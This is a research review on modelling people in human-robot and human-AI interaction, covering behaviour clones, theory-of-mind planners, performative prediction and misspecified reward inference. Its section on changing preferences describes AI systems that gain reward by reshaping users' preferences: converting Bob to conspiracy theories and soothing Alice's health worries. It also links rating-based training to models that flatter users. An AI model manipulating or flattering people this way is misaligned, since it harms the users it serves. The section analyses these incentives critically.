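An earlier version of the same paper, *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, January 2019), reached a different conclusion. According to its abstract, black-box approaches "eventually dominate" given enough interaction data. The two versions used nearly the same methods on different tasks.

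| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Where the robot starts | Behind the driver | In front of the driver, with trucks ahead |
| Best plan | Press the driver to make room | Merge in front so that the driver slows down |
| Black box trained on recordings | Never learned to pass | Never learned to merge in front |
| Black box trained on its own encounters | Almost matched the theory of mind, with about 100 times the data | Did not improve |
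| Altered drivers | Black box overtook on three of seven | Black box overtook on none of eight |

Even in the earlier version, "dominate" applies to only three of the seven drivers. The black box came to outperform the theory of mind when the driver weighed distance differently in different directions, planned one step ahead or panicked. With the one-step driver, the theory of mind stopped improving after about 250 samples. The black box moved ahead of it at 500 and levelled off at a much higher reward at around 1,000. It had learned that it could push this driver aside without a full lane change. With the other four drivers, the theory of mind also made errors, but they mattered little for overtaking, and it stayed ahead.

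The later version explains why the task makes such a difference. A robot that comes up fast behind a driver will usually make them move over, whatever it predicted. Even most wrong predictions have the driver leaving the robot's lane, so they still lead to the right plan. The robot therefore collected evidence of its influence on the driver without having to seek it out. In the merge task, the default plan was to give way, which produces no such evidence.

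In both versions, neither of which involved real drivers, the black box failed when it learned only from recordings, while the theory of mind needed far less data and transferred better. The versions differ on whether a robot's own encounters can make up for having no theory. The answer seems to depend on whether the robot's early, badly informed plans happen to provoke the reaction it needs to learn about.

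### Cloned cooks in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested their agents with real people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and often get in each other's way. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get 20 points for each serving.

For each of five kitchens, the researchers collected 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people. They divided the games in two and trained a behaviour clone on each half. One clone was the human model that an AI could train with, and the other stood in for a real person in tests. To make up for the small amount of data, they gave the clones 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion, instead of the raw game state.

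The clones broke down in situations that people seldom get into. They sometimes kept repeating the same action, such as walking into each other. People soon get out of such situations, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do in them. An added rule made a clone move at random after three steps in the same place.

The planning experiments show how much damage a small mismatch can do. A planner with an exact model of its partner did well, but one that used one clone as its model and played with the other often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or no reward. This happened even though both clones came from the same group of people in the same kitchen. It happened partly because the researchers removed all randomness from the players to keep the planning computation manageable, and a random step might have ended the loop.

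Training with a flawed clone still worked much better than training without a human model. Agents trained only with copies of themselves, or with a small population of other AIs, did very well together but badly with the stand-in human. In one kitchen, such an agent used only the top pot and waited beside it while its partner filled the bottom one. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the clone learned to use both pots.

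In the study with real people, 60 participants recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. One likely reason is that people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the stand-in clone couldn't do.

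The researchers had removed 41 games before this analysis. In some, the participant did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, participants mostly watched the AI or got in its way, apparently to find out where it would fail. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over the agent trained with copies of itself fell just short of significance (p = .06). These participants knew they would be playing with an AI, and a clone trained on pairs of cooperating people has no examples of somebody testing a machine. Excluding these games gives a fairer picture of cooperation, but a deployed agent would have to deal with people who behave this way.

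Later work, such as *BCR-DRL* (2024), still trains agents with these clones. *BCR-DRL* reports that its method works as long as people's behaviour follows the same patterns in training and testing. An agent's actions alone can break that condition.

### A structured substitute for the clone

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) replaced the clone with a hand-written theory of mind. At each step, their simulated cook lists the jobs that need doing, chooses one and moves towards it. Parameters fitted to recorded games control how far ahead it plans, whether it takes its partner into account, how often it pauses and how often it makes mistakes under a Boltzmann rule. Because the cook always works from a list of jobs, it has something sensible to do in any state of the kitchen.

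They tested this with unit tests, an idea borrowed from software engineering. Each test puts a player in an unusual situation where the right response is obvious, and records how often it responds correctly. The first three rows of the table give success rates, averaged over four new kitchens. The last row gives the average reward in ordinary games with a varied set of simulated partners.

| Test | Clone | Structured cook |
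|---|---|---|
| Unusual state, such as a finished soup left on the counter | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Awkward partner, such as one who blocks the onions | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Partner whose behaviour shows only over time, such as one who has stopped playing | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary games (reward) | 71.8 | 77.7 |

The two are close in ordinary games. They differ greatly only in situations that ordinary games rarely produce, so a developer who looked only at average reward would have missed the differences.

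However, the tests measure whether a player acts sensibly, not whether it acts as a person would. A real cook might overlook the soup on the counter, so the structured cook could score 0.81 and still predict people badly. But the clone's 0.21 is hard to explain as an accurate imitation of human carelessness.

The structured cook was also less useful as a training partner than one would expect from its scores. Agents trained with it instead of the clone coped somewhat better with unusual states, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers started the training games from a variety of states taken from human games. On the other measures, agents trained with the structured cook did no better than those trained with the clone, and sometimes did worse. Across all the settings, agents trained with structured cooks tended to do worse than those trained with clones. Knott and colleagues suspect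 that their structured cooks varied so much that it was too hard to learn to work with all of them.

The best results came from a mixed group of ten clones and ten structured cooks. It scored about as well on the unit tests as a group of clones and earned more reward in ordinary games. But the extra reward came entirely from one of the four kitchens, and half of the partners in those games were also structured cooks. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent on the unit tests.

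### Collecting data from the robot's own encounters

The standard remedy for compounding error is to train on the states that the learner itself gets into. Ross and colleagues proposed the best-known method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). It has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
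4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the extra cost grows with uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected so far. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT, so long tasks need many. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents, with a teacher policy supplying the answers.

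For a human model, the person is the expert, and her reactions to the robot are the answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest this approach for Overcooked, with people playing new games with the latest agent after each round of training. Researchers can query a teacher policy at any time and from any state, but people have to be present while the robot still predicts them badly. This is tedious even in a game, and on a road it is dangerous.

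The driving study shows a gap in the guarantee. The black box that retrained on its own encounters essentially followed this procedure, and it may well have become accurate in the states it reached. But DAgger works for imitation because the expert's answers show the learner what to do. In the merge task, the driver's reactions showed only what the driver would do and gave no hint that the robot should try a different plan.

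### Exploration and interventions

A robot can overcome this problem by sometimes trying plans that its model rates as poor. Swamy and colleagues think that better exploration could replace their idealised version, though it would require more data and lower the reward along the way. Small random changes to the steering are unlikely to be enough, because a merge takes a series of precise movements. The robot would have to attempt whole merges. If it did so in one encounter out of 50, it would need 5,000 encounters to collect 100 examples, and some of the early attempts would go wrong.

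Structure can make exploration more efficient. A theory of mind that is only roughly right can still help identify a merge worth trying, and a black-box model could then learn from the result how drivers respond. The researchers say their next step is to combine the two approaches, relying mostly on the theory while data is scarce.

Another option is to use recordings of people doing what the robot might do. Drivers merge in front of each other every day, so the robot wouldn't have to make the first attempts itself. But these recordings can mislead, because people tend to merge when the other driver is already leaving a gap. A network trained on them could learn that merging and slowing down go together without learning which causes which, and would then expect drivers to make room for a robot that merges when there is no gap.

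The robot needs to predict the response to an intervention, meaning what the driver will do if the robot merges at a time that doesn't depend on what the driver was about to do. Giving the model the robot's plan as an input isn't enough. The black-box model in the driving study had this input but learned not to use it, because the plans in its data never had much effect on the driver. The data has to include merges timed independently of the driver, for example by having the robot choose at random among safe moments. The theory-of-mind model could predict the response without such data, but only because it relied on the assumption that drivers slow down to avoid a collision, and it still relied on that assumption with the aggressive driver.

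## People who change their behaviour in response to the AI

After a few weeks, the woman with the mug no longer steps aside when the delivery robot comes within a metre of her. When the robot first started work, this situation was missing from the recordings. Now the situation is familiar but she responds to it differently, so this is a response shift. A model trained on the robot's first weeks has plenty of examples of this situation, but all of them now lead it to predict, wrongly, that she will step aside.

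Her behaviour could have changed for at least three reasons:

- She has learned that the robot always brakes, so there is no need to move.
- She knows that the robot learns from people's reactions, and she is standing still to teach it to go round her.
- She used to dislike being close to the robot and no longer minds.

She stands still in all three cases, so watching her won't show which is true, but engineers could find out with two tests. If she had been relying on the brakes, she would step aside again once they fitted weaker ones and told her. If she had been trying to teach the robot, she would step aside again once they told her it had stopped learning. If neither test changes what she does, either her preference has changed or standing still has become a habit.

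### Learning how the AI behaves

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much people adapt to an AI model. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator, with at least ten attempts each. Some people used DALL-E 2 and others used the more capable DALL-E 3, without knowing which.

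People with DALL-E 3 made closer copies than people with DALL-E 2. The researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, and this produced 51 per cent of the improvement. The other 49 per cent came from people writing different prompts after seeing what the better model could do. A prediction that assumed people would keep writing the same prompts would have missed about half the effect of the upgrade.

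### Acting with the model in mind

People also change their behaviour to influence what a system learns about them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a music player they had built. The 750 participants first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, each read one of three descriptions of how the player's algorithm learned their tastes. Participants told it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told it mainly used listening time.

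Nearly half of the participants said they change their behaviour in this way on the platforms they normally use. Some ignore songs they enjoy because they don't want to hear too many similar ones. A recommender that treats every ignored song as disliked will be wrong about these listeners' tastes.

Job applicants do something similar. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them, because they believed an AI would value analytical traits. In one study, participants answered the same questions twice, at least four days apart. Those who switched from a human assessor to an AI gave more analytical answers the second time, and those who switched the other way gave less analytical ones.

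The differences were fairly small. On a seven-point scale, the average analytical score in this study was 5.85 for people who expected an AI and 5.60 for those who expected a human. But PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) reports that, in the researchers' simulation, more than a quarter of those who passed a strict cutoff under AI assessment would have failed it under human assessment. Most of the evidence comes from people describing themselves in imagined applications. A pilot study with 278 real freelancers also found more analytical answers, although the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

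People can also rely less on an AI when they expect another person to review their use of it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could replace their own answer with an AI's recommendation. When the two differed, the control group followed the AI 79 per cent of the time. The rate was 6.9 percentage points lower among people who had been told that a researcher would review their use of AI. They also got fewer answers right, even though both groups earned money only for correct answers.

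### Lucas's critique

Economists faced the same problem in the 1970s. They fitted equations to past data on spending, investment and prices, then compared policies by changing the policy variables and leaving the fitted equations unchanged. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons are invalid, however well the equations had forecast in the past. The equations summarise decisions that depend on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations.

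One of his examples is the trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own product before they know how much prices in general have risen. If their own price rises more than they expected, they partly mistake general inflation for higher demand for their product, so they produce more. Suppose inflation averages 2 per cent, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent. In a year with 4 per cent inflation, output will be 1 per cent above trend. An economist looking at many such years will find a stable trade-off. But if the government raises average inflation to 4 per cent to increase output, sellers will come to expect 4 per cent, and output will return to trend.

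Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but he thought this was partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors. Engineers could do the same with a network that predicts the woman's movements, by retraining it every week. Its predictions for the following week might be excellent as long as the robot kept driving the same way, but they would be no guide to what she would do if the robot drove differently.

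The remedy is to model what stays fixed and work out the behaviour from that. Lucas expected sellers' ability and willingness to shift production between periods to be reasonably stable, because these depend on technology and tastes. The woman's stable preferences might be to get coffee and to avoid being hit by a robot. Together with her beliefs about the brakes, they explain why she stepped aside at first and later stopped doing so. This favours structured inverse planning over an end-to-end learner that has only learned the behaviour.

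The planner also needs to know what the person believes about the robot. Lucas argued that people's responses to a policy become predictable only when they and the forecaster share a view of what the policy is, so policymakers who want to predict those responses must tell citizens what the policy is. By the same reasoning, people's responses to a braking rule that engineers have announced should be easier to predict than their responses to a series of unannounced software updates.

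How much the critique matters in practice is an empirical question. Keynesian economists doubted that changes of this kind explained much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

### Are goals more stable than habits?

Lucas's remedy helps only if people's goals stay the same when their behaviour changes. In the music experiment, a short description of the algorithm changed how often people clicked "like", but it almost certainly didn't change their taste in music. Cen and colleagues model these listeners with a fixed utility function. A naive listener does whatever is most enjoyable now, while a strategic one also considers how each click will affect later recommendations. An inverse planner could recover the same tastes from both, but only if it knew which kind of listener it was observing and what that listener believed about the algorithm.

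*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants who thought their choices would train an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when it cost them money. According to WashU, the researchers' university, this continued after participants learned that their choices were no longer training anything.

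An inverse planner that explained the rejections as an attempt to teach an AI fairness would have wrongly predicted that they would stop at that point. Rejecting unfair offers may have become a habit that outlasted its purpose, or the experience may have made participants care more about fairness for its own sake, which would mean their goals had changed.

A preference inferred from how people treat each other may not carry over to how they treat machines. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five of its economic games, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with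 both.

It also depends on which goals and habits one compares. The woman's wish for coffee lasts ten minutes, while her habit of using the left-hand machine may last ten years. A general preference, such as disliking collisions, is more likely to stay fixed than her goal on a particular morning.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a mathematical account of models that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning, the data comes from a fixed distribution D. Here it comes from D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that results from using it:

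PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on example *z*. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model tested on the data that it would itself produce. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. Retraining a stable model gives the same model back.

Suppose a video app predicts how many minutes a man will watch each evening and queues that many minutes of video. With an empty queue he watches 10 minutes, and each minute in the queue makes him watch another *k* minutes:

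minutes watched = 10 + *k* × prediction

After each evening, the app retrains and predicts that he will watch as much as he just did. The stable prediction is 10 / (1 − *k*), because at that value the prediction matches his behaviour. Each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from this value by *k*.

| *k* | First five predictions (minutes) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8, 19.4 | Settles at 20 |
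| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4, 41.0 | Settles slowly at 100 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 | Keeps growing |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 | Never settles |

When *k* is 1, the prediction grows by 10 minutes every time. The man has to sleep at some point, so the equation can't hold for ever. A negative *k* describes somebody who does the opposite of what the app predicts.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

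ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the error, or how sharply it rises on either side of the best fit, and β limits how fast the error's slope can change. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann rule.) For the app, with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of *k*, so the condition is that *k* lies between −1 and 1.

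The theorem requires the model's error to have positive curvature and a limit on how fast its slope changes, and it requires people to respond weakly enough to the model. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing, and a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeats the warning. A neural network's error generally lacks the required curvature, so the guarantee doesn't cover networks like ToMnet. The framework also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data each time. This assumption fails for people who are still learning how a robot behaves and for people who keep a habit after it has stopped being useful.

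### Stable but not optimal

For the video app, the stable prediction is also the optimal one when *k* is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and their formula can also describe a choice of drink. In a made-up example, an assistant predicts the probability that a woman will choose coffee over tea. If it predicts 50 per cent, she chooses coffee 70 per cent of the time, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises that share by a fifth of a point. The stable prediction is 75 per cent, because she then chooses coffee 75 per cent of the time.

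But predicting 83 per cent gives the lowest average squared error, even though she then chooses coffee only 77 per cent of the time. The exaggeration adds a small error, but it also makes her choices less varied and therefore easier to predict. Ordinary retraining won't find this prediction because it takes the data as given, but a system that accounts for its own influence can.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond only weakly and the error meets an additional condition. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that, without such conditions, a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. It also gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

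*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that Perdomo and colleagues' framework assumes only that the data changes smoothly with the model, whereas other work on strategic behaviour starts from people's utility functions. Perdomo and colleagues therefore don't have to say why people respond as they do. In the second approach, a bank might assume, for example, that applicants alter their application whenever the better score is worth the effort, and then calculate how they would respond to a new model before using it. As in the choice between an end-to-end learner and an inverse planner, the bank can either observe the response, which means trying the model on real people, or derive it from assumed goals, which may be wrong.

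### When preferences change

Neither method is enough if the AI also changes what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change from one step to the next, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes.

In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied, but when she made the first request she might have been horrified by that outcome.

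In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one earns a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each theory he is shown after that earns +100. A system that adds up Bob's reward at each moment therefore gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The system can do this without intending to manipulate him, because his preferences are part of the environment that its actions can change.

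Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them. A system that maximises moment-by-moment reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the switch if the person's average reward after it can be higher than the best possible average without it. This is because any one-off loss of reward eventually becomes negligible. Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but creates others. For instance, it can favour clickbait, which earns reward immediately and only later makes users lose trust in the recommendations.

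Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by creating preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Early preferences become locked in, even if the person later rejects them |
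| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that course, and harmful influence is still possible |
| The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Doing nothing may be almost the only option left |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait and other influence that pays off immediately |
| One "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose that version, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
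| Every version they could become, each of which must be at least as satisfied as if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Recommenders that maximise clicks over time implicitly score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to scoring the whole interaction by the preferences they have at the end, which may help explain why such models flatter users.

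An AI that counts only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants to be a poet more than anything, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preference will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it while he is miserable.

The mathematics also can't show whether a change is good or bad. The same numbers used for Bob could describe a pupil who dislikes a subject until a tutor gets him interested. Retraining the system on Bob's answers doesn't settle the matter either, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories and the system will keep showing them to him. This outcome is stable, but the original Bob would have wanted to avoid it.

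Inverse planning with a fixed reward function fails here too. Suppose Alice chooses salad every day for 30 days and then a burger every day for 30 days. A Boltzmann model with a single reward function fits this record best by assigning both meals the same reward, so it predicts a burger on day 61 with a probability of only 0.5, which matches her behaviour in neither period. The model could let her reward function change over time, much as the best model of the moving dots allowed for changes of goal. But it would also have to model what changes her preferences, including the assistant's own influence. Even a perfect model of these changes would not settle whether the assistant should serve her earlier preferences or her later ones.

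The experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence of strategic behaviour than of lasting changes in preference. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants made a ranking, talked to an AI that argued for a different one, and could then revise their own. Without personalisation, 26.7 per cent reconsidered their ranking. Personalisation made people reconsider more often and move closer to the AI's ranking, but had no detectable effect on how they judged the AI. A revised ranking may reflect new information instead of a new preference, and it may not last. A developer who only asked users what they thought of the assistant would not have noticed that it was influencing them more.

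## How structured inverse planning fails when its assumptions are wrong

An inverse planner that gave Alice a single reward function couldn't predict either her month of salads or her month of burgers. Such a planner also needs a map of the scene, a list of candidate goals or rewards, a rationality model and an account of what the person believes, and any of these may be wrong too.

### What the planner has to assume

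Inverse planning can fail because the planner's map is wrong. If a camera misses the wall in the walled corridor, the planner treats the agent's first step left as a free choice and raises the probability of goal A to 0.88. The memorising network made the same mistake. BIPaCK, the inverse planner in the AGENT benchmark, mostly avoided such errors because it received the true position and size of everything visible. When a screen hid the middle of an agent's path, BIPaCK had to fill the gap with a fitted curve.

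If the true goal is missing from its list, the planner still divides a total probability of one among the listed goals. Suppose the agent in the open corridor wants to reach a cupboard just beyond A, but the list contains only A and B. After the agent takes two steps left, the planner assigns A a probability of 98 per cent, and no further observations can make it infer that the goal is the cupboard.

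With the wrong model of rationality, inverse planning can mistake a limitation for a preference. *Human irrationality* describes a short-sighted person in a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. She looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward and goes there. Under a Boltzmann model, she is assumed to have considered both, which implies that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In simulations with random decision problems and a car, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. When the program was given the correct bias, its accuracy varied much less from one bias to another.

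### A detour read as a preference

False beliefs cause a similar error. Suppose the woman with the mug can reach the coffee machine in three steps through a passage or in five steps past a window. She heard that the passage was closed for repairs but not that it has reopened, so she goes past the window every morning.

The planner's map shows an open passage, and the planner assumes she knows it is open. It considers two reward functions. In the first, she wants only coffee. In the second, she also enjoys the window, which adds 4 to the value of the longer route. With β = 1, the probability that she goes past the window is 0.12 under the first and 0.88 under the second. Each trip past the window therefore multiplies the odds that she enjoys it by about 7.4.

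If the planner initially assigns a 1 per cent probability to her enjoying the window, that probability rises to 7 per cent after one trip, 80 per cent after three and 99.6 per cent after five. After ten trips, the odds are about five million to one in its favour. But she doesn't care about the window, and once a colleague mentions that the passage is open, she will use it the next morning. The planner will still give the longer route a probability of 0.88.

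Suppose the planner's hypotheses had also included her believing that the passage was closed, again with a prior of 1 per cent. After ten trips, this explanation would be about 3.6 times as probable as the one involving the window. The planner's remaining uncertainty would be justified, because both explanations predict the same walk and only telling her about the passage would distinguish them.

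### Why more data makes the planner more confident

Bayes' rule measures how probable the candidates are relative to each other, not whether any of them is good. Each observation penalizes a candidate by the negative logarithm of the probability that candidate gave it. For a trip past the window, the penalty is 2.13 for the coffee-only explanation and 0.13 for the window explanation. After ten trips, the gap of 2 per trip adds up to 20, which multiplies the odds in favor of the window explanation by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

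With enough data, the posterior settles on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the person's real behaviour. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its probability under the model, and averages this over the actions the person takes. It is zero only if the two probabilities always match. The closest candidate's predictions may still be far from that behaviour, and the candidate may assume the wrong reward.

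*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, splits the assumed model's misfit into two parts. The first is the misfit the true human model would have with the same reward, and the second is the average log-ratio between the true and assumed models. Collecting more data averages out the chance variation in both parts but doesn't eliminate the second.

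### How far wrong the reward can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan asked whether a nearly correct human model guarantees a nearly correct reward. They write π* for the person's true policy, π̃ for the assumed one, θ* for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the parameters that best fit the recordings under the assumed policy. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between θ̃ and θ*, and error in the human model by the KL divergence between π* and π̃.

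In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. The paper proves that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of recordings and any small number ε, there is a possible person whose policy differs from the model by less than ε in every state, but whose inferred reward has more than half the largest possible squared error.

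In the paper's example, a person chooses a number from 0 to 1. Low numbers earn more if θ is near 0, and high numbers earn more if θ is near 1. She follows the Boltzmann rule, except that when θ is almost 0, she wildly overrates a tiny interval around one number. If that number is 1 and the observer sees her choose it, the observer infers that θ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0.

If the interval is narrow enough, her policy is almost the same as the Boltzmann rule, but she will almost never choose a number inside it. Hong and colleagues accept that the example is contrived, since it places the bias on exactly the actions that the observer recorded, and they consider it unlikely in practice.

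Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under a condition on how behaviour depends on the reward, the expected error has a limit:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The average on the right covers only the states that the person visits, with her true reward. The condition, called strong log-concavity, requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount *c* as the reward parameters change. Each action then has a single best-fitting set of parameter values, and the fit gets steadily worse away from it.

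With unlimited data, no model can predict the person better on average than her true policy does, so a wrong reward can fit better than the true reward by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, a reward at a given distance from the best-fitting one must fit worse by at least *c*/2 times that distance squared. If the KL divergence is small, the true reward must therefore be close to the best-fitting one.

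If *c* is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2. If *c* is only 0.01, the limit rises to 4, which is useless for a parameter between 0 and 1. In the walled corridor there is no curvature, because the first step is equally probable for both goals.

The condition can also fail in an ordinary-looking task. The paper describes a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so a step up could be explained by either range.

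For particular biases, the paper also limits the divergence itself. If a person has false beliefs about where her actions lead, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, Δ is the largest error in her beliefs and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward is still worth after a delay of one step. In the paper's own gridworlds there are five actions, the goal is worth 3 and γ is 0.98, so the multiplier is 75,000. A belief error of 0.01 gives a limit of 750, although the program was only choosing among goal rewards between 1 and 4. The formula shows that the limit shrinks in proportion to the bias, but it says little about how large the error will be.

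In the gridworld experiments, simulated demonstrators either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In a lunar-landing game, others misjudged how much power the lander needed or were still learning to fly. In all cases, small errors in the model of the human came with small errors in the inferred reward.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a behaviour clone on these games and blended it with a near-optimal model. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as they increased the clone's share of the blend.

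This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve a human model, but the test conditions were favorable. The clone served as the true human policy, so every blend moved directly towards the right answer. A researcher who corrects one bias but overlooks another can't count on doing the same. Each task also had only one unknown number. The theorem bounds the error in the inferred reward, but not the harm from acting on it. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments magnify small disagreements about reward, so they can't bound performance in an unknown environment.

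### BIPaCK and the low wall

An inverse planner can have the right structure and still fail because of one badly estimated quantity. BIPaCK calculates an agent's costs as a weighted sum of the forces needed to move it, and estimates the weights from training trials. In type 2.3 of AGENT's action-efficiency scenario, an agent that has cleared an obstacle meets a smaller one and should take a more efficient path over it. Because BIPaCK had learned the wrong costs, it sometimes predicted that the agent would go round the smaller obstacle instead.

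| Training data | BIPaCK on type 2.3 | ToMnet-G on type 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | .85 | .95 |
| Type 2.3 held out | .80 | .45 |
| Whole scenario held out | .75 | .75 |

A single human observer scored .86. When the training data included this type of trial, the end-to-end network ToMnet-G did better than the planner. When this type was held out of training, the network did slightly worse than guessing, while the planner's score fell by only .05. When the whole scenario was held out, the two did equally well, so even a built-in planner and physics engine gave no advantage.

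The familiarisation videos partly corrected BIPaCK's costs. Shu and colleagues report that its performance would have fallen by a further 10 to 15 per cent if it had not updated its estimates from each agent's videos. This correction was possible because the costs were adjustable, and the videos could not have corrected any assumption that was fixed in the model.

### Wrong theories that transfer well

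A flawed theory can still make the better predictions in a new situation. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this with gambles. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group. Each answer was a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that a participant considered as good as a gamble with two possible prizes.

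They compared two economic theories with two black-box learners. Expected utility theory had one adjustable parameter, for how quickly extra money loses value. Cumulative prospect theory had four, which also allowed for people treating gains and losses differently and misjudging probabilities. The black boxes were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives the most weight to recorded gambles similar to the new one.

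When the training and test data came from the same group, both black-box models beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was only 1.06 times that of the random forest, while expected utility's was 1.21 times.

The researchers then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each model's error by the lowest error any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the test group. A score of 1 means that the model predicted the new group as well as the best model fitted to that group. Across all pairs of groups, the middle 90 per cent of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest sometimes transferred as well as prospect theory, but when it transferred badly its errors were much larger.

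Andrews and colleagues found that flexible models' disadvantage came more from changes in the gambles than from learning the quirks of one group of people. Thirty of the groups came from a single international study, in which nearly all participants answered questions about the same 27 gambles. When the researchers used only these groups, the ranges of transfer error were practically the same for all the methods. People in different countries valued the same gambles differently, and this response shift worsened the predictions of both theories and black boxes. The theories had an advantage under covariate shift, when the new group faced different gambles.

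In a simplified example from the paper, expected utility theory and a decision tree both learn only that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. If another group values the same gamble at $4, both models are wrong by $1. People value a second gamble, a 10 per cent chance of $20 and otherwise $10, at $11. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11, because it applies the same attitude to risk to the new prizes. The decision tree has seen only the first gamble, so it predicts $3 again, which is less than the smallest prize of $10.

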